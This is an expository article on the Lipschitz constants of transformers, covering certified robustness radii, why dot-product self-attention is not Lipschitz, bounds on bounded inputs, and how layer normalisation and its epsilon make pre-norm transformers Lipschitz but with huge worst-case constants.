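# Which formal guarantees hold for transformers that have no useful Lipschitz bound

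## What is a Lipschitz constant, and how does it become a guarantee?

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers (the pixels of an image, or the vectors that stand for words) and returns numbers (scores for the possible labels, or for the possible next words). A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If a network has Lipschitz constant 5, moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most five times that distance, from any starting point and in any direction. The constant is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who used the idea in an 1864 study of Fourier series.

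The limit matters because trained networks can be extremely sensitive. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes too small for a person to notice could make image classifiers give wrong labels. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Testing can find adversarial examples, but showing that none remain takes a proof. Many proofs about neural networks, including those on robustness, generalisation, privacy and control, assume that the network has a Lipschitz constant, preferably a small one. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, fits that assumption badly. Some of the proofs therefore fail for transformers, some still hold but give useless bounds, and some never needed the assumption.

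### The definition, and what has to come with it

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. The double bars are a norm, a way of measuring the size of a vector. If no finite L works, the function is not Lipschitz. For a real network the smallest L is usually out of reach, and what people can prove is a Lipschitz bound: an upper limit on the constant, which may lie far above the true value.

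The Lipschitz constant can also be described using the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs. At any point, the Jacobian's spectral norm, which is its largest singular value, is the most the function can stretch a very small step from that point. The Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance equals the largest spectral norm that the Jacobian reaches anywhere (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018, *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*). The steepest point therefore sets the constant for the whole function, even if no realistic input is near it.

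A local Lipschitz constant avoids this by restricting x and y to a neighbourhood of one input. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the local constant of a smooth function approaches the spectral norm of the Jacobian at that input. As it grows, the local constant rises towards the global value. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) reports the same pattern for provable bounds. In simulations on three image classifiers, the local bounds were well below the global bound for small perturbations and close to it for large ones.

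A Lipschitz constant depends on the input space and the norm. For example, the function f(x) = x² has slope 2x. It has no Lipschitz constant over all real numbers, because its slope grows without limit, but its constant is 2 between −1 and 1, and 200 between −100 and 100. Similarly, self-attention, the central operation of the transformer, has no finite Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs but has one on any bounded set.

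The choice of norm can change the numbers just as much. Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of squared changes, while the maximum norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. Altering every pixel of a 28 by 28 image by 0.036 is a change of 0.036 in the maximum norm and about 1 in Euclidean length. The two can differ by a factor of up to the square root of the number of coordinates, which is 28 for this image and 2,000 for a text of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), each a vector of 4,000 numbers. For raw text, which has no such coordinates, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) points to the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. Distances below are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

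### From a constant to a certified radius

A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest. Its margin at an input is the highest score minus the second highest. Suppose the margin is M and the function from the input to the whole vector of scores has Lipschitz constant L. Then no change of the input shorter than

M / (√2 · L)

can alter the prediction. That distance is a certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the result in this form, and the argument takes only a few lines.

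Let δ be the change in the input, c the winning class and j any rival. Suppose the score of c changes by a and the score of j by b. These are two coordinates of the change in the output, so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². The lead of c over j shrinks by at most |a| + |b|, which is at most √2 · √(a² + b²) and therefore at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. If this bound is less than M, c stays ahead of every rival.

The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the winning score falls and the rival score rises by the same amount. Luo and colleagues give the general factor for the p-norm as 2^(1 − 1/p), which is 2 for the maximum norm.

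With a margin of 2, the certified radius is 1.41 if L = 1 and 0.0014 if L = 1000. In an ordinary image file, where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, the smallest change to one pixel is a move of 0.0039. The certificate for L = 1000 is true, but its radius is smaller than that change, so it covers no altered image that the file format could store.

A large margin doesn't help without a limit on L. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten, so the radius doesn't change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots an example on a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2 on that photograph, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

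Any proved upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can replace L in the formula, although a looser bound gives a smaller certified radius. An underestimate is not valid because it may give a radius that is too large. Sampling many inputs and taking the steepest slope is therefore not enough, since the function may be steeper between the samples. A local Lipschitz constant is sufficient if it holds over the whole certified ball. The Jacobian at the input alone is not, because the function may be steeper at nearby points.

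As Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A confidently wrong classifier can give the same wrong answer throughout the certified ball. Researchers therefore usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

### How bounds combine across layers

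A deep network is a chain of simpler functions, and the usual way to bound its Lipschitz constant is to multiply the bounds for its layers. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together stretch them by at most 6. Twelve layers, each with constant 2, give a bound of 2¹² = 4,096, so a margin of 2 guarantees a radius of only 0.00035.

The Lipschitz constant is easy to find for many parts of a transformer. For a linear layer, it is the spectral norm of the weight matrix. For the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it is 1. Luo and colleagues give a constant of about 1.13 for GELU, a smoother activation, and 1/2 for the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.

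When a network adds the outputs of two functions, the Lipschitz bound for the sum is the sum of their constants. A residual connection adds a function's input back to its output, so x becomes x + g(x), and the bound is 1 plus the constant of g. If g has constant 1, the bound doubles from 1 to 2. This is exact when g(x) = x, because the sum is 2x. But when g(x) = −x, the sum is zero for every input, so its true constant is 0, and the rule still gives 2. A transformer with twelve blocks has 24 residual connections, and even if the function inside each one had constant 1, the product rule would give a bound of 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million.

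Szegedy and colleagues used the product rule in 2013. Their bounds for the eight layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 793,000. Scaman and Virmaux got 36 million for the same architecture with different weights. They also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so there is probably no efficient method that always finds it.

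Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with only two input numbers, for which a grid search over the input plane finds the true Lipschitz constant quite closely. They compared this constant with the product of layer norms and with SeqLip, their own tighter bound, which handles neighbouring layers in pairs.

| Layers | Product of layer norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
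| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The networks hardly get steeper until the last row, but the product bound ends up more than a thousand times too high. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives two reasons for such gaps. First, the direction that a layer stretches most is often one that the previous layer cannot produce, so the two layers' worst cases do not occur together. Second, ReLU and pooling layers tend to pull points together, but the product rule does not account for this shrinking.

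Tsuzuku and colleagues took a small image classifier with ordinary training and split the gap between its certified radius and the smallest adversarial change they could find into three factors. The factor was about 40 between the product-style bound and the global Lipschitz constant, 1.13 between the global and local constants, and 1.82 between the local constant and the adversarial change. These are estimates, because the two constants come from the steepest gradients found in a search. The median certified radius was 0.012, and the median adversarial change was 0.97. They then trained the same network with a loss that rewards a large margin relative to the bound. The three factors fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02. Most of the original gap therefore came from the bound, and training could remove most of it, at least in a network of that size and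 type.

A huge bound is thus weak evidence that a network is fragile. Szegedy and colleagues noted when they introduced the method that a sufficiently small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not imply that they exist.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model first cuts its text into tokens and looks up a vector for each in a table, the embedding. (A transformer for images cuts the picture into patches and maps each patch to a vector.) The result is a matrix X with one row per token. A stack of identical-looking blocks, each with its own weights, then updates the rows. In most current language models a block does this, as *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) sets out:

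Z = X + Attention(Norm(X))

X′ = Z + FeedForward(Norm(Z))

Self-attention is the only step in which tokens exchange information. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. For each token, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token, divides by the square root of the key's dimension, and applies a softmax to get positive weights that sum to 1. The token's new vector is the average of all the values under those weights:

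Attention(X) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows, and d is the dimension of a key. Models that generate text set the weights on later tokens to zero. In practice, several of these operations, called heads, run in parallel, and another matrix combines their results. Both the query and the key depend on the input, so their dot product grows with the square of the input.

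The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. In the original design it is a linear layer, a ReLU and another linear layer, so the product rule applies directly. The Llama and Qwen models use a variant, SwiGLU, that multiplies two functions of the same input, so its slope can also grow with the size of the input.

Normalisation keeps the vectors at a steady scale. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates, divides by √(σ² + ε), and then applies a learned scale and shift. Here σ² is the variance of the coordinates and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the mean and divides by the root mean square. The original transformer normalised after each residual addition (post-norm). The formulas above normalise before each sub-layer (pre-norm), which leaves an unbroken path of additions, called the residual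 stream, from the embedding to the last block. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) traces the residual stream in the Qwen-2.5 family. After the last block, these models apply one more RMSNorm, a matrix that produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax that turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

### Three possible outcomes

A theorem that holds for every network with a Lipschitz constant does not apply to a transformer that has no such constant on the inputs in question. The transformer may still have the property the theorem guarantees, such as robustness or privacy, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

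Restricting the inputs to a bounded set can make the Lipschitz constant finite, as it did for x². The resulting guarantee is usually vacuous, meaning that the proof applies but its bound is too weak to rule out anything of interest. The radius of 0.0014 for a stored image was an example. Whether a bound is vacuous depends on its use, and the same radius might be adequate for a sensor whose readings never err by more than 0.001.

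A usable guarantee needs a proof that applies to the transformer and gives a strong enough result. One way to get this is to change the architecture until a small Lipschitz bound holds. Another is to analyse the network around a single input, if that local analysis is tight enough. A third is to use a proof that doesn't depend on the network's Lipschitz constant, as in randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input.

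## Is self-attention Lipschitz?

Self-attention is not Lipschitz when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. If every token vector has norm at most R, self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, but that constant can grow with the square of R and the square root of the number of tokens.

Both kinds of growth are easier to see when the attention formula contains only the input X and the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V that produce the queries, keys and values. With A = W_Q W_Kᵀ / √d, a head computes

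Attention(X) = P X W_V, where P = softmax(X A Xᵀ).

The entries of X A Xᵀ are the scores, one for each pair of tokens, and row i of P holds the attention weights of token i. Token i "attends to" token j when its weight on j is large.

### A proof with three tokens

In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved that dot-product self-attention is not Lipschitz in any p-norm, assuming only that none of the weight matrices is zero. The p-norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of its coordinates' absolute values. Euclidean length is the case p = 2, and the maximum norm is the limit as p grows.

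Let each token be a single number, set every weight to 1, and take the tokens t, c and −c. The first token's scores are t², tc and −tc, so its output is

f(t) = (t·e^(t²) + c·e^(tc) − c·e^(−tc)) / (e^(t²) + e^(tc) + e^(−tc)).

At t = 0 all three exponentials equal 1, so each weight is 1/3 and the output is the plain average of the tokens, which is 0. The numerator is 0 at that point and has slope 1 + 2c². The denominator is 3 and has slope 0. The quotient rule then gives

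f′(0) = 1/3 + 2c²/3.

The slope is 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. It grows without limit as c increases, so no finite L satisfies the definition. The slope is one entry of the Jacobian, and in every p-norm, a matrix's norm is at least as large as any of its entries, so self-attention isn't Lipschitz in any p-norm. The mask in text-generating models doesn't bound the slope either, because a zero token in the last position still attends to c and −c.

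The general proof by Kim and colleagues follows the same steps. With N scalar tokens, one of them zero, the corresponding derivative is 1/N plus the product of the token variance, the query weight and the key weight. The derivative is still unbounded when bias terms are added to the queries and keys. When Kim and colleagues searched numerically for the input with the largest Jacobian norm, the norm diverged.

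### Why the slope has no limit

If its attention weights were fixed, an attention head would be a linear map with a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖P‖ · ‖W_V‖ for inputs of any size, where ‖·‖ is the spectral norm. In the three-token case, the slope would then be 1/3. The remaining 2c²/3 arises because the attention weights also depend on the input.

The output is an average of the tokens, so it always stays within the range they span, but there is no limit on how fast it can change within that range as a token moves. With c = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to 5.76. With c = 100, moving it from 0 to just 0.01 moves the output from 0 to 57.5. Making the other tokens ten times larger lets a tenth of the change in input produce about ten times the change in output, so the slope rises about a hundredfold.

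The growth comes from the multiplications on either side of the softmax, not from the softmax itself. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the softmax's Lipschitz constant is 1/2 in every p-norm, where most earlier work had assumed 1. The value cannot be lowered, and two equal scores with all the others 20 lower give a measured ratio of 0.49999995. The scores are products of tokens, so a small move of the first token changes its scores by c times as much. The resulting weights then multiply values of size c. Together, the two multiplications contribute a factor of c², which the softmax's factor of 1/2 cannot offset.

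If a function f has a Lipschitz constant below 1, the residual layer y = x + f(x) is invertible, and repeating the step x ← y − f(x) recovers the input. Kim and colleagues also tested this procedure on randomly initialised attention with 64 tokens, one of them zero, after scaling the attention output by 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. It failed for dot-product attention but worked, with enough scaling, for a variant that computes scores from distances and has a Lipschitz constant. The failure rules out the usual way of computing an inverse, but an inverse may still exist.

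### What holds on bounded inputs

Attention has continuous derivatives, so it has a finite Lipschitz constant on any closed, bounded set of inputs. In a real transformer, normalisation usually keeps the inputs bounded. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the constant is finite on such sets for cross-attention, in which the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. Self-attention is the case where the two sequences are the same. The sequence lengths have to be fixed.

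That a constant exists says nothing about its size. If the three scalar tokens may be as large as R, the constant is at least 1/3 + 2R²/3. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved an upper bound for one head with n tokens, each of length at most R:

L ≤ √3 · ‖W_V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n).

For large tokens, this bound grows like R²√n. The proof in the paper's appendix gives n + 1 where the theorem has 4n + 1, and the paper also states n + 1 for masked attention. With n + 1, the bound for three scalar tokens of size up to 10 and unit weights is 346, so the true constant in that case lies between 67 and 346. For a layer with several heads, a valid bound is the sum of the heads' bounds, each multiplied by the norm of that head's output projection matrix.

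The factor of √n comes from the case where every token attends almost entirely to the same one. If W_V is the identity matrix, moving that token by a distance δ moves each of the n outputs by about δ, so the output as a whole moves by a Euclidean distance of about √n · δ. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) had already derived a bound with a factor of √n for bounded inputs, and Castin and colleagues showed that this growth actually occurs.

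Their example places one token at one point and the other n − 1 together at another, both along an eigenvector of A, so that the crowd attends to the single token. If the crowd's weight on that token is w, the Lipschitz constant is at least w√(n − 1). The weight is

w = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) e^(−2R²γ)),

where γ is a number computed from the eigenvalues of A. It stays above 1/2 as long as n is below about e^(2R²γ). In BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, Castin and colleagues found R²γ to be between roughly 100 and 1,000. Even the lower figure allows about 10⁸⁷ tokens, so the condition holds for any real text.

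At 131,072 tokens, √n is 362, and the example shows that the constant is at least 181. If R²γ is 100, then ‖A‖R² is at least 100 too, and the upper bound with n + 1 is at least 63,000 for the same W_V. The two bounds grow at the same rate with n, but the upper bound is at least about 350 times the lower one. The three-token case shows that the constant can grow with R², and the crowd example shows that it can grow with √n. Castin and colleagues show growth with the product R²√n only when n is close to e^(2R²γ), which is far beyond any practical length.

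The factor √n also depends on the choice of norm. One can measure a change by the largest distance that any single token moves, instead of the Euclidean length over all tokens together. An intermediate step in the proof by Castin and colleagues then gives a bound of

‖W_V‖ (1 + 2‖A‖R²)

for a sequence of any length. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, proved a Euclidean bound that is exactly √n times this number, and it is always lower than the formula with 4n + 1.

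Changing the architecture can also remove the factor. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (Pethick, 2026) uses attention weights whose rows and columns both sum to 1. Each token then receives a total weight of 1, and averaging with those weights never increases Euclidean distances.

### Very long sequences

With R fixed, a bound that contains √n grows without limit as the sequence gets longer. Another line of work avoids this by representing a sequence as the distribution of its tokens in space, regardless of how many there are. Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *On the Regularity of Attention*, treated attention as a map between probability distributions and proved that it is Lipschitz on bounded domains. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. This approach can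 also compare sequences of different lengths, as they noted in an earlier version, *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020).

Castin and colleagues use a root-mean-square version of the same distance and give the bound

L ≤ ‖W_V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) e^(2‖A‖R²).

This bound holds for every n and also limits the ordinary Euclidean constant. Masked attention depends on the order of the tokens, which a plain distribution does not record. Castin and colleagues therefore attached a position to each token and allowed mass to move only between equal positions. With this change, the same bound holds for masked attention.

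The bound that doesn't depend on n grows exponentially in R². For ‖A‖R² = 100 and ‖W_V‖ = 1, it is about 10⁸⁹. The √n bound at the same values is about 63,000 for 131,072 tokens, so it is the better choice for models like BERT and GPT-2. The exponential bound can be lower when the scores are small. For ‖A‖R² = 1, it is 30, which is below the √n bound for sequences of more than about 145 tokens.

A better proof could not remove the exponential altogether, because Castin and colleagues found sequences of about e^(2R²γ) tokens at which the local Lipschitz constant grows like (γR²/2) · e^(γR²). These sequences again consist of one token set against a very large group of others.

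### A bound that uses the attention weights

The bounds so far depend on the sizes of the tokens and the weight matrices, so they are the same for every input of a given size. Yudin and colleagues bound the local Lipschitz constant at one particular input X, using the attention weights that the head computes there:

local constant ≤ ‖W_V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2 ‖A‖ ‖X‖² m).

Here ‖P‖ covers the effect of averaging moved tokens with unchanged weights, and the rest covers the change in the weights. The number m is the local Lipschitz constant of the softmax, taken for the token where it is largest. If p₁ and p₂ are a token's two largest weights, Yudin and colleagues prove that the softmax constant for that token is at most

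p₁ (1 − p₁ + p₂).

This expression reaches its maximum of 1/2 when two tokens share all the weight equally. A small change in their scores then shifts weight directly from one to the other. Near-one-hot attention, in which one token has almost all the weight, is much less sensitive because that token's score is so far above the others that a small change hardly affects its weight. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the expression is about 0.02. Attention spread evenly over many tokens is also insensitive, because a small change in a token's score changes its weight by only a fraction of an already small value. For 1,000 equal weights, the expression is 0.001.

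Neither near-one-hot nor even attention is enough to make the attention layer as a whole insensitive. Near-one-hot attention brings m close to zero, but ‖P‖ can still be as large as √n if all tokens attend to the same one. Even attention brings ‖P‖ down to 1, but m falls only to 1/n and ‖X‖² can be as large as nR², so their product can still be as large as R². For example, the zero token in the proof by Kim and colleagues has perfectly even attention, but its slope is still about 100 when there are a thousand other tokens, half at 10 and half at −10. Even attention does make the layer insensitive when the tokens point in many different directions, because ‖X‖² is then well below nR².

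The bound can also be too pessimistic. Castin and colleagues note that if all tokens are identical and W_V is the identity, the true local constant is 1. The formula gives 1 + 2‖A‖R² because it does not account for shifts of weight between identical tokens having no effect on the output. In the worst case, the bound grows in proportion to n, faster than √n. On images passed through ViT-L, a large vision transformer, Yudin and colleagues nevertheless found it tighter than the earlier bounds.

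The three-token case with c = 10 shows how much the result depends on the input. In the table, only the first token changes. The weights are the first token's attention weights on itself and on the tokens at 10 and −10, and the last two columns describe the whole layer.

| First token | Its weights | Its output | Local constant | Bound from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 67 | 134 |
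| 0.1 | 0.25, 0.66, 0.09 | 5.76 | 42 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 0.01, 0.99, 0.00 | 9.92 | 1.5 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 10.00 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The steep region is narrow. Once the first token reaches 1, nearly all its attention is on the token at 10, and its output barely depends on its own position. The local constant levels off near √2 because the outputs for the first token and the token at 10 now both copy the token at 10.

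Castin and colleagues proved a general version of this. If one multiplies all the tokens in a fixed sequence by an ever larger factor, each token's attention becomes one-hot, and the limit of the local constant is at most ‖W_V‖√n, which does not depend on R. The exceptions are sequences in which some token's highest score is an exact tie, as it is for a zero token. The set of these exceptions has zero volume, so a randomly chosen sequence is almost never one of them, but they still affect certificates for nearby inputs. At t = 1 the table gives a bound of 1.5, but moving the first token by a distance of 1 can bring it to t = 0, so any Lipschitz certificate that covers this distance has to use a constant of at least 67.

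## Does layer normalisation make the whole transformer Lipschitz?

Layer normalisation makes the whole transformer Lipschitz if it is applied before every sub-layer and the small constant ε in its denominator is positive. The Lipschitz constant is then finite even when input vectors can be arbitrarily large, but it may be around 10¹²⁰. It is finite because normalisation shrinks large vectors, which limits the slope of attention. It can be so large because normalisation also enlarges small vectors, and so has a steep slope near zero.

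### Bounded inputs for every sub-layer

Layer normalisation divides a token's centred coordinates by √(σ² + ε), which is never less than their spread σ. The root mean square of the result is therefore at most 1. For a token with D coordinates, a learned scale γ and a learned shift β, Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, proved that the output has length at most

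√D · (max|γ| + max|β|)

whatever the input. With 4,096 coordinates, a scale of 1 and no shift, the limit is 64, even for a token that was a million times longer before. Attention that follows a normalisation layer therefore always works on a bounded set, and the radius R of that set depends only on the layer's learned parameters, as Castin and colleagues note. This effect does not need ε. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) proves that every normalised coordinate stays within √D even when ε is zero.

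Many recent feed-forward layers also need bounded inputs to have a finite Lipschitz constant. Squared ReLU, which squares the output of a ReLU, has slope 2x for positive x, so it has no Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Neither does SwiGLU. Normalisation bounds the inputs, which gives both layers a finite constant. If the weight matrices have spectral norm 1 and R is 64, no hidden value exceeds 64, and a squared-ReLU layer has a constant of at most 128. The same reasoning gives a bound of about 134 for SwiGLU.

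### The slope of normalisation itself

Write s for √(σ² + ε), x̂ for the normalised token before scale and shift, and C for the matrix that subtracts the mean from every coordinate. The Jacobian of layer normalisation is then

J = (1/s) · diag(γ) · (C − x̂x̂ᵀ/D).

C is a projection, so it never lengthens a vector. Subtracting x̂x̂ᵀ/D only shortens vectors further, because the squared length of x̂ is at most D. Multiplying by γ lengthens a vector by at most max|γ|. As s is never below √ε, Emadi's bound follows:

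Lipschitz constant of layer normalisation ≤ max|γ| / √ε.

With a scale of 1 and the common setting ε = 10⁻⁵, the bound is about 316. Unlike most Lipschitz bounds, it is nearly exact. When all of a token's coordinates are equal, σ and x̂ are zero and the Jacobian is diag(γ)C/√ε. Its spectral norm equals the bound for a scale of 1 and is at least √(1 − 1/D) times the bound for any other scale. Kim and colleagues had earlier proved a bound in the maximum norm that is about D times larger, which they described as loose.

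The slope depends heavily on the token's spread. For a scale of 1, the largest stretch is 1/s:

| Spread σ of the token | Stretch with ε = 10⁻⁵ | Stretch with ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 302 | 707 |
| 0.01 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

RMSNorm has the same Lipschitz constant. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) gives its exact Jacobian, which has the form above without C and with the root mean square in place of the spread. At the zero vector, the Jacobian's spectral norm equals max|γ|/√ε. *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025) also bounds the Jacobian, but more loosely, by limiting each entry to √(2/ε). The two normalisations are steep in different places. A token whose coordinates all equal 5 is at the steepest point of layer normalisation, but RMSNorm scales changes to it by a factor of at most 1/5.

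The Lipschitz constant also depends on where ε is added. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) adds it to the sum of the squared coordinates instead of their mean, which raises the constant by a factor of √D, to about 20,000 for 4,096 coordinates and the same ε.

### What goes wrong when ε is zero

Without ε, layer normalisation maps the two-coordinate token (s, −s) to (1, −1) for every positive s and to (−1, 1) for every negative s, so an arbitrarily small change in s across zero flips the output's sign. The function is undefined at s = 0, and no value assigned there would make it continuous. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) makes the same point about any token with zero variance and fixes the problem by adding ε.

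The original definition of layer normalisation had no ε. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) report that every implementation they know of adds one, but they also show what the original version can do. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that if all of a transformer's operations on single tokens are Lipschitz, one symbol in a string of n symbols can affect the output by at most a constant multiple of 1/n. On a task like PARITY, deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, such a transformer's confidence must therefore fade as strings get longer.

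Chiang and Cholak built a two-layer transformer, at first without normalisation, that solves PARITY at every length. For even n, the size of its deciding score is proportional to 1/n², so its confidence fades as n grows. They then added a layer that places the score s and its negative −s in an otherwise zero vector of dimension D and normalises it with ε = 0. The two entries become ±√(D/2), however small s was, so the network can be made as confident as desired at any length. Hahn's theorem does not apply here because one of its premises fails. With a positive ε, the confidence fades again, though more slowly than without normalisation.

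Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that the official implementation of LipsFormer, a transformer designed to be Lipschitz, sets ε to zero where it normalises queries and keys. They warn that this may rule out any Lipschitz bound.

### Putting the sub-layers together

The three-token example from the previous section shows both effects of normalisation. With tokens t, c and −c, the slope of attention at t = 0 was 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. Applying RMSNorm first, with ε = 10⁻⁵, turns c and −c into almost exactly 1 and −1, so the slope of attention at t = 0 falls to 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. But RMSNorm itself has slope 316 at zero, so the two together have slope 316. This is worse than without normalisation for c = 10 but better for c = 100, and it stays at 316 even if c is a million. The residual connection adds 1, which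 makes the total 317.

The general argument has the same steps. A pre-norm sub-layer computes x + g(Norm(x)), where g is attention or the feed-forward layer. Norm has a finite constant on all inputs, and g has one on the bounded set that Norm produces. The bound for the sub-layer is therefore

1 + (constant of Norm) · (constant of g on that set),

and Emadi multiplies two such factors to bound a whole block. Multiplying over all blocks, the final normalisation and the output matrix gives a finite bound for the transformer, from its input vectors to its scores. In Euclidean distance this requires a fixed maximum sequence length. Emadi measures a change by the token that moves most, so one bound holds for every length.

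A pre-norm transformer with a positive ε in its layer normalisation is therefore Lipschitz, even though attention alone is not. Theorems that assume only that some Lipschitz constant exists apply to it. Kim and colleagues concluded that the standard transformer is not Lipschitz either, but their diagram shows the original post-norm design.

Post-norm transformers compute Norm(x + g(x)), so the first attention layer receives the raw input. The slope still grows with c² after normalisation. In the three-token example with c = 10, the sum x + g(x) has slope 68 at t = 0, and RMSNorm then multiplies this by 316. Emadi's bound for post-norm blocks therefore starts at the second block, and the first block needs a separate limit on its inputs. Real inputs usually have one, since pixels have a fixed range and a language model's vocabulary table contains finitely many vectors.

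### A constant of 10¹²⁰

Take a pre-norm transformer with 24 blocks, each with one attention and one feed-forward sub-layer. Suppose that g has constant 1 in all 48 sub-layers, that every scale is 1 and that ε is 10⁻⁵. The bound is then

(1 + 316)⁴⁸ ≈ 10¹²⁰.

The certificate now applies, but a classifier with this constant and a margin of 2 would have a certified radius of about 10⁻¹²⁰, which is too small to be useful.

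The assumption that g has a Lipschitz constant of 1 is also optimistic. For attention with 32 heads, 128-dimensional keys, 4,096-dimensional tokens and weight matrices of spectral norm 1, Emadi's formula gives a constant of about 23,000. Including the layer normalisation before it raises this to 7 million for a single sub-layer.

For some transformers this bound is tight, although products of layer bounds are often far above the true Lipschitz constant. One example takes a single token as input, uses RMSNorm, and has weights that make every g the identity. (A ReLU feed-forward layer can do this by handling the positive and negative parts separately.) Each sub-layer then adds the normalised token to the original token. At the zero vector, every sub-layer multiplies small changes by exactly 317, so the true Lipschitz constant is 10¹²⁰.

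The same network is far less steep elsewhere. Each sub-layer adds a vector with a root mean square of nearly 1, so the token soon leaves the region where normalisation amplifies. The local constant can be worked out exactly:

| Root mean square of the input token | Local Lipschitz constant after 48 sub-layers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹²⁰ |
| 0.000001 | 46 million |
| 0.01 | 4,800 |
| 1 | 49 |

A slope of 10¹²⁰ also cannot persist over any appreciable distance, because the additions that two inputs receive differ by a root mean square of at most 2 per sub-layer, or 96 in total. The slope can therefore hold only for input changes below about 10⁻¹¹⁸, which is far smaller than the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic, about 10⁻⁴⁵.

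### How close trained models come to the worst case

A token approaches the worst case only if its spread is well below √ε, about 0.003, at every normalisation layer. In a pre-norm network, once a single sub-layer adds a vector of ordinary size, the spread is no longer that small at later layers unless a later sub-layer cancels the addition almost perfectly.

Measurements on GPT-2 suggest that such tokens are rare in ordinary text. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) builds on an earlier observation that the spread of the residual stream varies little from one text to another. The exceptions are the first token and the end-of-text marker, whose spread is much larger, so normalisation damps changes to them. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) shows that, after fine-tuning, models up to GPT-2 XL can use fixed numbers in place of the measured spread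 with only a small increase in prediction loss. Attention in the altered models no longer has bounded inputs. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* suggests that some tokens grow so large in pre-norm models because they receive unusually strong gradients during training, and a larger token passes a smaller gradient back to earlier layers.

The worst-case bound also predicts training stability poorly. Adding a second normalisation after each sub-layer, before the residual addition, would raise the bound in the example from 10¹²⁰ to 10²⁴⁰. Yet *Peri-LN* (2025) reports that sudden jumps in the gradient were rare with this arrangement and frequent in pre-norm models. These gradients are taken with respect to the weights, so they are only indirect evidence about sensitivity to inputs.

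Some tasks push a model towards the steep region. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, define the "blowup" of a transformer on an input as essentially the product, over its layers, of the largest factor 1/√(σ² + ε) at any token. They prove that a transformer with fixed weights can compute PARITY on longer and longer strings only if its average squared blowup keeps growing, roughly with the square root of the length. This is because flipping any one bit changes the right answer, so the network has to amplify that small difference.

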